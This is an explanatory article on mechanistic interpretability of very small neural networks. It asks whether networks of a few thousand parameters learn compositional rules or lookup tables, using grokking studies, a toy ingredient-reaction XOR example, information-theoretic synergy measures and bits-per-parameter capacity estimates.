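# Can a few thousand parameters learn compositional rules? Mechanistic interpretability of very small neural networks

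## Tiny networks, parameters and reverse engineering

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations turn a neural network's inputs into its outputs, and where in the network they happen. Most of this research concerns the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which have billions of parameters (a parameter is one number that training can change). A smaller line of work studies networks with roughly ten to ten thousand parameters, each with one narrow job such as adding two numbers or finding the second-largest number in a list. From here on, "tiny network" means a network in that range. Researchers use "small", "tiny" and "toy" for networks with anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred thousand parameters, so the parameter count is a better guide to a network's size than these labels.

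A neural network that answers correctly may have learned the rule behind the answers, or it may have learned a regularity in its training examples that happens to give the same answers. It is hard to tell which in a model with billions of parameters, but a reader can inspect every parameter in a network that has only ten.

### What a small network computes

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds one more adjustable number (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. The usual choice in tiny networks is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as max(0, x), which turns a negative total into 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The last layer gives one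 score, or logit, for each possible answer, and the network's output is the answer with the highest score.

A simple network's parameters are its weights and biases. An example network in lecture slides from the University of British Columbia has 3 inputs, a layer of 4 neurons and 2 output neurons. Every input connects to all 4 neurons, and each of those connects to both outputs, which makes (3 × 4) + (4 × 2) = 20 weights. Each of the 6 neurons also has a bias, so the network has 26 parameters in total.

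*AlgZoo* (2026), a collection from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One of them reads two numbers, one at a time, and has to pick out the second-largest, which here is the smaller of the two. It has two neurons, A and B, and no biases. Its ten parameters are all weights: two from the input to A and B, four that carry the values of A and B from one step to the next, and four from A and B to the two output scores. The network uses the same weights at both steps, so each weight is counted once.

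ARC also give a version with weights set by hand, all of them +1 or −1, that never errs. The input enters A with weight +1 and B with weight −1. Between steps, each neuron passes its value to itself with weight −1 and to the other with weight +1. The score for "the first number is smaller" is A − B, and the score for "the second is smaller" is B − A. Suppose the numbers are 3 and then 1. After the first step A = max(0, 3) = 3 and B = max(0, −3) = 0. After the second, A = max(0, −3 + 0 + 1) = 0 and B = max(0, 3 − 0 − 1) = 2. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second number, correctly. A little algebra shows that the same thing happens for every pair:

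A = max(0, second − first), B = max(0, first − second)

One of the two neurons holds the difference between the numbers when it is positive, and the other holds it when it is negative. Ten parameters therefore cover infinitely many inputs, which no stored list of answers could do.

Many tasks involve symbols such as words, but a network can't multiply a word by a weight. It therefore uses an embedding, a table that gives each symbol its own short list of numbers. These numbers are also parameters, so a table of 100 symbols with three numbers each adds 300 parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them along with the others.

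Transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, add attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw on the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the standard form. At every position the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It multiplies the query at one position by the key at another, entry by entry, then adds up the products and divides by a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that sum to 1, and the position receives a mixture of the values in those shares. Broadly, attention moves and combines information across positions, while the ReLU layers transform it at each position separately. Both are useful for adding two long numbers. According to Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist who maintains a public contest for the smallest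 transformer that can add ten-digit numbers, attention pairs up the matching digits and the ReLU-type layers do the arithmetic on each pair.

### Training, test sets and grokking

Few researchers set weights by hand. Training starts from random numbers and improves them by gradient descent. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's scores are on a batch of examples. For each parameter, calculus gives the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter grew slightly. The parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.001, the parameter drops by 0.002. A training run consists of thousands of such steps. Many runs also use weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight towards zero, so a weight stays large only if its size helps lower the loss.

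Success on training examples proves little, because the network may have stored them. Researchers therefore keep back a test set of examples that are not used to adjust the parameters. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a transformer on addition modulo 113, where totals wrap around to 0 after 112, so 112 + 3 gives 2. They used about 3,800 of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs for training and the other 9,000 or so as the test set. A held-out combination is a test pair whose two numbers both appeared in training, but never together.

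A network can fit its training set long before it does well on the test set. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer of about 400,000 parameters, excluding embeddings, on division on a 97-hour clock (modulo 97). It fitted the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get the held-back half right. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that in their own network the general mechanism grows gradually while test accuracy is still poor, and accuracy jumps when weight decay removes the memorised answers. The delay depends heavily on settings. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, report that a network with too little weight decay keeps its memorised solution.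 With more it generalises late, with more again it generalises straight away, and with too much it learns nothing. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, found weaker forms of the effect on images, film reviews and molecules. On x³ + xy² + y, one of the more complicated formulas that Power and colleagues tried, the network had not generalised after 100,000 steps even with 95% of the table to learn from.

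### Taking a network apart

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network computes its outputs, which a test set does not show. Researchers disagree somewhat about what counts as understanding that computation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) judge knowledge of a network's mechanisms by whether it lets someone predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical aim. They compare the work to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software. The researcher breaks the network into parts, hypothesises what each part does, and tests the hypothesis. If the hypothesis fails, the researcher has either divided the network incorrectly or misdescribed the parts.

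A circuit is the part of a network's weights and units that carries out one identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it more formally as a portion of the network's computational graph, in which the nodes are components and the edges are the flow of information between them. The circuit in the 10-parameter network is the whole network, while a circuit in a language model may be a handful of components among thousands.

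An ablation removes or overwrites a part of a network to find out what depends on it. In the hand-set network above, if we overwrite neuron B with 0 just before the output and give the network 3 and then 1, both scores come out as 0 and it has no answer. With 1 and then 3, the outcome doesn't change, because B was already 0. So B matters exactly when the first number is larger. Nanda and colleagues applied the same kind of test to their transformer, and removing the components central to their explanation brought accuracy down to chance. An ablation gives evidence that the network relies on a part, but establishing what the part computes takes further work.

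Researchers study networks that perform one algorithmic task mainly because they already know the true rule, and so know what to look for. Pearce and colleagues trained a one-layer network on 1,200 strings, each made of thirty 1s and 0s. The correct output was 1 if the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s, and the other 27 digits were noise. Early in training, the network had large weights on all thirty digits and did no better than chance on new strings. Later, the weights on the noise digits shrank to almost zero and test accuracy became perfect. Anyone who knew the rule could see from the weights that the network had stopped using the noise. For an ordinary language task, nobody can specify in advance which weights should shrink to zero.

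Small tasks and networks are also easier to examine completely. Modular addition, the usual name for clock arithmetic, has so few possible inputs that researchers can check every one, and a person can inspect each weight of a network with a few hundred parameters. Training takes so little compute that it can be repeated many times. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on the task of 1s and 0s under different settings. They compare such models to the fruit flies of neuroscience, which are small enough for biologists to map connection by connection. Large models lack these advantages. According to Barez and colleagues, an explanation of a large model often captures one pathway and misses others that contribute to the same behaviour, and the work grows steeply with model size. ARC think the ambitious side of the field has focused too much on partly understanding enormously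 complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones.

### Forty ingredients

An invented example, with no experiment behind it, illustrates the possibilities. It has 40 ingredients, 20 of hidden type 0 and 20 of hidden type 1, and two ingredients react exactly when their types differ. A network receives the names of two ingredients and has to output whether they react. It never receives the types, and the names don't indicate them. The networks of Power and colleagues also worked with bare symbols, and had to fill in the gaps of an incomplete table, which their paper likens to solving a Sudoku. The network can learn about an ingredient such as salt only from the pairs that include it.

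Of the 780 different pairs, 400 react and 380 do not. Suppose 600 go into the training set and 180 into the test set. A network could reach its answers in at least three ways.

The network could act as a lookup table, storing a separate answer for each pair. It may then be right on all 600 training pairs, but on the remaining 180 it can do no better than chance.

The network could be an additive model, which gives each ingredient one score for how reactive it is and predicts a reaction when the two scores add up to more than some threshold. This does not work for the full set of ingredients, because every ingredient reacts with exactly 20 of the other 39, so none is more reactive than the rest. It could still do fairly well on an unbalanced training set. If the training pairs happened to combine salt mostly with ingredients of the other type, a high score for salt would give the right answer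 most of the time, and the weakness would show only on different pairs.

The network could instead use the rule by storing one hidden type for each ingredient and comparing the types of the two ingredients in a pair. This works for pairs that never occurred in training, provided each ingredient appeared often enough for the network to learn its type.

The three solutions need different numbers of parameters, so a network's size affects which of them it can fit. Printed with one parameter to a line and 50 lines to a page, the 10-parameter network would take a fifth of a page. ARC's 432-parameter network, which its researchers said in 2026 they could not yet fully explain, would take nearly nine pages. The contest that Papailiopoulos runs started from a 6,080-parameter transformer, which the coding assistant Claude Code trained to add ten-digit numbers. It would take about 120 pages. The modular-addition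 transformer of Nanda and colleagues is well outside the tiny range. It has about 226,000 parameters, based on its layer sizes and excluding biases, and would take about 4,500 pages. A language model with ten billion parameters would take 200 million pages.

The first hundred or two hundred of those pages may have room for a genuine rule about how elements combine. Does training a network of that size ever produce such a rule, or only stored answers and scores that are added together? What evidence from the network's answers or its weights could distinguish these possibilities?

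## What a compositional rule is, and what a synergy is

Before asking whether a network has learned a rule, we need a definition of a rule that excludes a stored list of answers. A compositional rule gives the answer y for two elements a and b in the form

y = F(g(a), g(b))

where g gives the property of each element that matters and F is a fixed way of combining two properties. With the 40 ingredients, g gives the hidden type, 0 or 1, and F gives "react" when the two types differ. In addition modulo 113, g gives the number that each symbol stands for, and F adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more.

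Any lookup table fits this formula, because g can return the ingredient's name and F can be the whole table of 780 answers. So F must also be much shorter to write down than the table, and it must not mention individual elements. The ingredient rule meets both requirements. It needs one type for each of the 40 ingredients and one answer for each of the four type combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11), so 44 yes-or-no entries determine all 780 answers, including those for pairs missing from the training set.

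The difference between a rule and a table is a matter of degree. Suppose the ingredients had 20 types with two members each, and the answers for pairs of types followed no pattern. F would then be a table of 210 entries. It would still predict some unseen pairs, because ingredients of the same type behave alike, but most of the knowledge would be stored answers.

### Additive models and the interaction contrast

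Written as a formula, an additive model with one score s per element is

f(a, b) = s(a) + s(b)

with a threshold on the total for yes-or-no questions. The interaction contrast measures how far a function departs from a plain sum:

f(a, b) − f(a, 0) − f(0, b) + f(0, 0)

Here 0 stands for a baseline, such as leaving the element out. Suppose a plant grows 10 cm untreated, 12 cm with fertiliser, 13 cm with extra light and 20 cm with both. Fertiliser alone adds 2 cm and light alone adds 3 cm, so an additive model predicts 15 cm with both. The contrast is 20 − 12 − 13 + 10 = 5 cm, the growth that the separate effects don't explain. The simplest definition of synergy is a nonzero contrast. In an additive function the scores cancel, so the contrast is always zero. Conversely, if the contrast is zero for every pair, the function is additive, because f(a, b) = f(a, 0) + f(0, b) − f(0, 0), which is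 one score per element plus a constant.

None of the 40 ingredients is a natural baseline, but any of them can serve as one. If a reaction counts as 1 and no reaction as 0, and the baseline is a type-0 ingredient, the contrast for two type-1 ingredients is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. This pattern, in which the output is 1 exactly when the two inputs differ, is called XOR ("exclusive or").

A threshold lets an additive model handle some functions whose contrast is not zero. The function AND, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, has a contrast of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Yet a model that adds the two inputs and answers yes above 1.5 gets every case right. XOR is out of reach even with a threshold. For a proof, let salt and sugar have type 0, and vinegar and lemon type 1:

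- The reacting pairs, salt–vinegar and sugar–lemon, have total scores that add up to s(salt) + s(sugar) + s(vinegar) + s(lemon), and so do the non-reacting pairs, salt–sugar and vinegar–lemon.
- Both reacting pairs must score above the threshold and both non-reacting pairs must not, so the first sum would have to be larger than the second, which is impossible.

An additive model can still come fairly close by scoring type-0 ingredients 0 and type-1 ingredients 1, then predicting a reaction when a pair's scores sum to more than 0.5. This model is right on all 400 reacting pairs and on the 190 pairs of two type-0 ingredients, but wrong on the 190 pairs of two type-1 ingredients. Its accuracy is 590 out of 780, or 76%.

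No other choice of scores does better. If we subtract half the threshold from every score, the model predicts a reaction when a pair's total is positive, so the sign of the score with the larger absolute value decides the prediction. The model therefore predicts that each ingredient reacts with either all or none of the ingredients whose scores are smaller in absolute value. It can be right only about those of a single type, so the number of correct predictions for each ingredient is at most 20, and at most the number of ingredients with smaller scores. Adding up these limits over all 40 ingredients gives at most 590 correct pairs.

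### Synergy as information

A second definition of synergy uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. If an outcome has probability p of being "yes", its uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The mutual information between an input and an outcome is how much learning the input reduces the outcome's entropy, on average. Synergy is the information two inputs give about the outcome together, minus the sum of what each gives separately.

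Suppose we pick one of the 780 ingredient pairs at random. Of these, 400 (51%) react, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.9995 bits, or about 1 bit. If we learn that the pair contains salt, there are 39 possible partners, and 20 of them react. That is still 51%, so we gain 0 bits, and the same is true for every other ingredient. Learning both ingredients settles the outcome and gives the full 1 bit, so all of the information is synergy. *Functional Information Decomposition* (Bohm, Ragusa and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures for XOR on two binary inputs and calls it pure synergy.

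An additive model reaches 76% even though each ingredient gives 0 bits, because the model receives both ingredients and applies its threshold to their total. Zero bits means that nobody could do better than the base rate from one ingredient alone.

### Why the measures differ on AND

The information in AND is harder to divide between its inputs. With four equally likely input combinations, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits, and knowing both inputs removes all of it. If only one input is known, half the time it is 0 and the output must be 0. The other half it is 1 and the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is 1 bit of entropy. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so one input gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. Bohm and colleagues subtract each input's contribution from the total and get a synergy of 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits.

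Another measure, synergistic disclosure, gives 0.311 bits for AND. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes it as the most information a signal can carry about the output while carrying none about either input alone. For AND, the best such signal is whether the two inputs differ. If they differ, the output is certainly 0, and if they match, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average remaining uncertainty is again 0.5 bits, so the signal gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

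The two inputs and the signal each give 0.311 bits, for a total of 0.934. That is 0.123 bits more than the 0.811 available, so some of the information overlaps. Subtraction counts the overlap as information from the single inputs and gives a synergy of 0.189 bits. Synergistic disclosure counts it as information from the pair and gives 0.311, which is higher by the same 0.123 bits.

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, gives the overlap a place of its own. It divides information about an outcome into four kinds: redundant (available from either input), unique to a, unique to b, and synergistic (available only from both). The quantities we can compute relate to them as follows:

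- information from a = redundant + unique to a
- information from b = redundant + unique to b
- information from both = redundant + unique to a + unique to b + synergistic

This gives three equations and four unknowns, as Riedl and Rosas note, so someone has to choose a value for one of the unknowns. For AND, the equations reduce to synergy = 0.189 + redundancy. It is unclear how redundant the inputs of AND are, because they are independent of each other, but when both are 0, either input alone is enough to determine that the output is 0.

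*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) compares the choices that keep all four quantities from going negative. For AND, these put redundancy between 0 and 0.311 bits and synergy between 0.19 and 0.50 bits (23% to 62% of the total). One widely used convention sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single contributions, which always gives the largest possible synergy. Van Santen and colleagues regard both ends of the range as defensible, because the three known quantities don't show whether the two inputs carry the same content. The choice makes no difference for XOR, because each input alone gives 0 bits and redundancy must therefore be 0. For functions where the measures disagree, a synergy figure needs the name of the measure beside it.

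Simple subtraction also fails when the inputs depend on each other. Suppose a and b each consist of two bits. They always share the same first bit, and their second bits are independent. The output reports the shared bit and whether the second bits differ. Each input alone gives 1 bit of information about the output and the pair gives 2, so subtraction gives a synergy of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. This misses the synergy in comparing the second bits, because the redundancy in the shared bit cancels it.

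Bohm and colleagues avoid this problem by treating every possible combination of inputs as equally likely, which makes the inputs independent. Their figure therefore describes the function itself and doesn't depend on which cases a dataset contains. The same measure computed on a dataset can differ a great deal. If a training set pairs salt mostly with ingredients of the other type, salt gives information about the outcome in that set, although it gives none over the full table.

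Missing cases cause more trouble. Suppose an investigator has seen only the outputs for 00, 01 and 10, which are 0, 1 and 1. The function could be XOR, or OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Bohm and colleagues show that the synergy could then be anything from 0.189 bits (OR) to 1 bit (XOR). The 76% additive model for the ingredients is an OR of the two types, so it perfectly fits any training set that lacks pairs of type-1 ingredients. With a tiny network, at least, the investigator can run the missing case to find out which function the network computes.

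### Three inputs and a single score

Many tools for explaining a network's output assign one signed number to each pair of inputs. Users read a positive number as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves that these numbers can't represent what happens in a three-way XOR, where the output is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1. Pearce and colleagues trained their network on the same rule, with 27 noise digits added.

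The proof starts from a simple property of the function. Fix some of the inputs at their actual values, draw the others at random, and average the output. If even one of the three inputs is random, the average is ½. If all three are fixed, the result is the true output, 0 or 1. The interaction contrast for the first two inputs then depends on the third:

- With the third input random, the contrast is ½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0.
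- With the third input fixed, it is 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = ½ if the true output is 1, and 0 − ½ − ½ + ½ = −½ if the true output is 0.

Some scoring methods, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, keep pair effects separate from three-way effects and give every pair a score of 0. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, average over both situations and give +¼ or −¼. Neither result describes the function well. A score of 0 suggests that the inputs don't interact. Scores of +¼ and −¼ make half of the eight input combinations appear synergistic and the other half redundant, although the function never changes and none of its inputs is redundant.

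Aghilar and colleagues instead propose three numbers for each input, based on how much the prediction error falls when that input is added to various sets of other inputs. The unique part is the smallest fall. The redundant part is the fall when the input is added to the empty set, minus the smallest fall. The synergistic part is the largest fall, minus the fall for the empty set. In three-way XOR, the error is ½ until all three inputs are present and 0 after that. Each input therefore reduces the error only when the other two are already present, so its unique, redundant and synergistic parts are 0, 0 and ½. They also trained two-layer networks on this function with a fourth, irrelevant input, and the three relevant inputs were again mainly synergistic.

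Aghilar and colleagues present the theorem as an exact failure on this function only, although they expect the same problem wherever all the interaction involves three or more inputs. The score of 0 is correct for pairs of inputs, since no two inputs have a joint effect while the third is random. A single score for all three inputs together would be +½ or −½ and would reflect the effect. The proposed profile is also limited. A two-input XOR gives the same profile, (0, 0, ½), so the profile does not show how many inputs take part or which rule combines them.

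### Rules without synergy, and synergy without a rule

Suppose a separate coin flip decided whether each of the 780 pairs of ingredients reacts. By luck, some ingredients would react slightly more often than others, so knowing one ingredient would give about 0.02 bits on average. Knowing both would give 1 bit, of which about 0.96 bits would be synergy, almost as much as under the hidden-type rule. But there would be no types and no F shorter than the table. A network could only store the answers, and its guesses about pairs missing from the training set would be no better than chance. A table of arbitrary bonuses for particular pairs also has synergy but no shorter rule.

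Synergy of this patternless kind is normal. *Statistical Dark Matter* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) studied probability distributions over several variables, drawn at random with no rule behind them, using a measure that is negative when synergy outweighs redundancy. As the number of variables grows, the measure's average falls without limit and the share of synergy-dominated distributions approaches 100%. Among bell-curve (Gaussian) distributions with eight variables, it took more than 1,000 draws to find one in which redundancy dominated. The paper leaves open whether synergy also dominates in real systems, since evolution, for example, may favour redundancy as protection against errors.

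A shopping bill is the opposite case. g gives the price of each item and F adds the prices, so the rule gives the total even for baskets that nobody has bought. The interaction contrast is always zero. An additive model is therefore the correct rule for some tasks, and a shortcut only when the intended rule is not additive.

The information measure is less reliable here. The table below assumes two inputs, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. For the bills, 1 means the item is in the basket.

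| Function | Interaction contrast | Bits from each input alone | Bits from both | Bits left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| OR | −1 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Bill for two items at 1 each | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Bill for items at 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both bills are plain sums, but one has half a bit of synergy. When the items have the same price, a bill of 1 does not show which item is in the basket, and this ambiguity produces synergy. When the prices are 1 and 2, every basket has a different total, so there is no synergy. Van Santen and colleagues report 0.5 to 1.0 bits for the sum of two binary inputs, depending on the measure. Because pure addition can produce synergy in bits, an investigator who wants to know whether a network goes beyond addition should also compute the contrast.

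One weakness of the contrast is that it depends on the scale of the output, so the same rule can have synergy on one scale and none on another. Multiplication is a rule in which g gives a number and F multiplies. With a baseline of 1, the contrast for 3 × 4 is 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6. On a logarithmic scale, the contrast is exactly zero because log(ab) = log a + log b.

The choice of scale matters for networks because they compute scores (logits), which researchers often convert to probabilities. Suppose a network starts from a score of −4 for "yes", and each of two inputs adds 2. The scores are additive, but the standard conversion turns −4, −2 and 0 into probabilities of 0.018, 0.119 and 0.5, so the contrast in probabilities is 0.5 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.28. Van Santen and colleagues simulated many additive models of this kind and found synergy in 86% of them when they used the convention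 that gives the largest synergy. In 46% of the models, the synergy came only from the convention, and a different measure would give none. In the remaining models with synergy, every measure that keeps the four quantities from going negative would give some, even though the scores were plain sums.

XOR is different, because changing one input from 0 to 1 raises the output when the other input is 0 and lowers it when the other input is 1. No rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs can remove this reversal, so no additive model fits on any such scale. This makes a reversal stronger evidence than a large contrast, but only against the additive model, since the coin-flip table also has many reversals.

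Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) connect synergy with generalisation in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that if two functions carry the same total information about an input and some random noise, the more synergistic one depends less on the noise alone and should generalise better. In image-recognition networks with 20 to 110 layers, their synergy measure had a correlation of −0.79 with the gap between training and test performance. That measure concerns how the content of an image combines with the random crops and flips applied during training, which is quite different from a rule about how elements combine. Westphal and colleagues also note that most synergistic functions are irrelevant to any given task. The coin-flip table, for example, has nearly maximal synergy but does not generalise at all.

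Detecting an interaction therefore does not show that a network has learned a rule. A reversal excludes the additive model but not the lookup table, and a rule can exist without an interaction, as the shopping bill shows. Van Santen and colleagues similarly argue that, for data in general, a claim about mechanism, such as two causes acting jointly, needs assumptions from outside the measured distribution. Evidence that a network has learned a rule has to show that the same g and F produce the answers for many different pairs. It can come from the network's answers on held-out combinations or from its weights.

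## How many parameters a rule needs, and how many a lookup table needs

A network can apply the hidden-type rule for the 40 ingredients with 46 parameters. Forty of them form an embedding with one number per ingredient, 0 for type 0 and 1 for type 1. Call the numbers for the two ingredients in a pair a and b. The ingredients react when a and b differ, so the network only has to compute the distance between them:

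|a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

This takes two neurons. One has input weights +1 and −1, the other −1 and +1, and each has an output weight of +1, which adds six parameters. For salt (0) and vinegar (1), the neurons give 0 and 1, so the output is 1. For salt and sugar (both 0), the output is 0. An output above ½ counts as a reaction. ARC's hand-set network for the second-largest number ends up with the same two differences in its neurons.

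One neuron would not be enough to compute XOR. ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so a single neuron followed by a threshold is an additive model, and no additive model can compute XOR.

### Storing the table instead

The same kind of neuron can also store answers that follow no rule. Picture the answers as a grid, with a row for each possible first ingredient and a column for each possible second one. Give a neuron a weight of 1 for some of the rows and some of the columns, and a bias of −1. It is then active only where one of its rows crosses one of its columns. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, an account of experiments with random tables, illustrates this with a 3 × 3 grid:

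| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One neuron covers rows 1 and 3 in columns 1 and 3, and another covers rows 1 and 2 in column 2. Adding the two reproduces the grid. The ingredient rule suits this scheme well because two neurons are enough for its whole 40 × 40 grid. One covers the cells where a type-1 row meets a type-0 column, and the other covers the cells where a type-0 row meets a type-1 column. A grid without such a pattern needs many more neurons.

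In the experiments, a network with one hidden layer received two symbols and had to reproduce a random grid of 0s and 1s. With embeddings fixed at random values, training succeeded once the number of parameters reached about half the number of cells. Each cell is one bit, so the network stored about 2 bits per parameter. The best weights the experimenter could construct by hand stored 1.58 bits per parameter, so it remains unclear how the trained weights store more.

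At 2 bits per parameter, a table of all 1,600 ordered pairs of ingredients would take 800 parameters. A network that ignores order needs to store only the 780 pairs of different ingredients, which takes 390. For m ingredients, the rule takes m + 6 parameters and the ordered table about m²/2, so the gap widens as m grows. With 400 ingredients, the rule takes 406 parameters and the table 80,000, but with four ingredients the table is smaller, at 8 parameters to the rule's 10.

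### Measured bits per parameter

The figure of 2 bits is not fixed. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, measured it in very small transformers. They generated lists of random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object (as in "Paris, capital of, France"), and looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn the whole list. They trained each model for up to 40,000 passes through its list and searched over training settings for every list length.

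For 45 facts, the narrowest model had about 240 parameters, calculated from its layer sizes and including embeddings, and stored 0.72 bits per parameter. For 780 facts, it had about 3,500 parameters and stored 1.80 bits per parameter. From 1,560 facts (about 6,800 parameters) upwards, storage levelled off at between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. The paper's main result is that the required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The total number of parameters grows much faster, because every new subject adds a row to the embedding table, which held 99% of the parameters in the largest model.

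Larger language models give similar figures. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even after each parameter was rounded to 8 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) found 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, and a change in numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reported a lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, for two-layer transformers trained on random labels.

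Part of the spread comes from training time. Basareh and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li got 2 bits per parameter when the model saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. Architecture matters too. A transformer with the newer OLMo-3 design memorised 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while one with the GPT-2 design needed a width of about 14. A lookup table for the 1,600 ordered ingredient pairs would need about 2,200 parameters at 0.72 bits per parameter, or about 440 at 3.6 bits.

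### The capacity argument

These measurements allow an argument from size. It has three premises:

- A plain lookup table with n entries, each equally likely to be any of V answers, holds n × log₂ V bits.
- A network with P parameters stores at most c × P bits, where c is its number of bits per parameter.
- The network answers nearly all n entries correctly.

If n × log₂ V is larger than c × P, the separate answers don't fit into the weights, so the network must be using some regularity in the table.

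The weak point is c, because it describes what training has achieved, not what weights could hold. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that a transformer can memorise n sequences with roughly √n parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. A million yes-or-no answers would then need only thousands of parameters, but to hold a million bits, each parameter must be a number with hundreds of digits. Computers usually store a parameter in 32 bits or fewer, which sets a strict limit. Fifty 32-bit parameters could in principle hold the table of 1,600 ordered pairs. The 46-parameter network can hold at most 46 × 32 = 1,472 bits, so even by the strict limit it is too small for that table, though not for the 780 unordered pairs. For networks between the strict limit and the measured one, the argument depends on the observation that gradient descent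 does not pack weights so tightly.

A claim that a network gets "nearly all" answers right should also state the accuracy, because a lookup table can be smaller if it makes some errors. To get a fraction q of random yes-or-no answers right, a network needs at least 1 − H(q) bits per answer, where H(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability q. For 90% accuracy this is 0.53 bits, so a lookup table for the 1,600 pairs needs about 850 bits, or 425 parameters at 2 bits each. That is about half the size of a fully accurate table.

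Even when all the premises hold, the conclusion rules out only the plain lookup table. A network could instead combine the additive model for the ingredients with a stored list of the pairs that model gets wrong. The additive model has 40 scores and a threshold, and it is right on 590 of the 780 pairs. Marking the other 190 as exceptions takes about 625 bits, or 312 parameters, which brings the total to about 353. This hybrid has no hidden types, and it fits in a network slightly too small for the 390-parameter table.

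### Three tasks

| What the network stores | Entries | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 3.6 to 0.72 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient pairs, ordered | 1,600 | 1,600 | 800 | 440 to 2,200 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 12,769 | 87,000 | 44,000 | 24,000 to 121,000 |
| Ten-digit addition, whole pairs | 10²⁰ | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 0.9 to 4.8 × 10²¹ |
| Ten-digit addition, digit by digit | 200 | 864 | 430 | 240 to 1,200 |

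A network with 4,000 parameters could store the whole table for the ingredients at any of the measured rates, so being small by the field's standards doesn't show how it gets its answers. Size begins to count as evidence only below a few hundred parameters.

Addition modulo 113 has a larger table. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits, so the full table takes 87,000 bits. Because a + b = b + a, about half of the entries are redundant, which leaves about 44,000 bits. A network of 10,000 parameters holds at most 36,000 bits at the highest rate above. A network this small that gets nearly the whole table right is therefore not a plain lookup table, unless it stores information more densely than these measurements suggest. The 226,000-parameter transformer of Nanda and colleagues could have stored the table several times over, so its size doesn't show whether it learned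 the rule or memorized the table.

A rule for this task takes far less room. Give each symbol its own number (113 parameters) and let t be the sum of the two. Three neurons compute t, ReLU(t − 112) and ReLU(t − 113). For whole numbers, the last two differ by 1 when t is 113 or more, and are equal otherwise. The answer is therefore

y = t − 113 × (ReLU(t − 112) − ReLU(t − 113))

To choose among the 113 possible answers, the network gives each answer k the score 2ky − k², which is highest when k equals y. This takes two parameters per answer, or 226. The three neurons' six input weights, three biases and three output weights bring the total to 351. This construction shows that a rule can be more than a hundred times smaller than the table, although trained networks have found a different method, based on sines and cosines.

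For ten-digit addition, the capacity argument rules out a network that stores a separate answer for each of the 10²⁰ pairs, since no computer could hold them all, but it does not rule out one that stores a table for single digits. At each position, written addition needs two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. The result is one of 20 numbers, from 0 to 19, and gives the digit to write and the next carry. This table takes 864 bits, and the 6,080-parameter transformer that was the starting point for Papailiopoulos's contest could hold at least five copies of it. A network that had memorized the table could add numbers that were not in its training data, because it would use the same table at every position. Its rule would be compositional, with F itself stored as a list.

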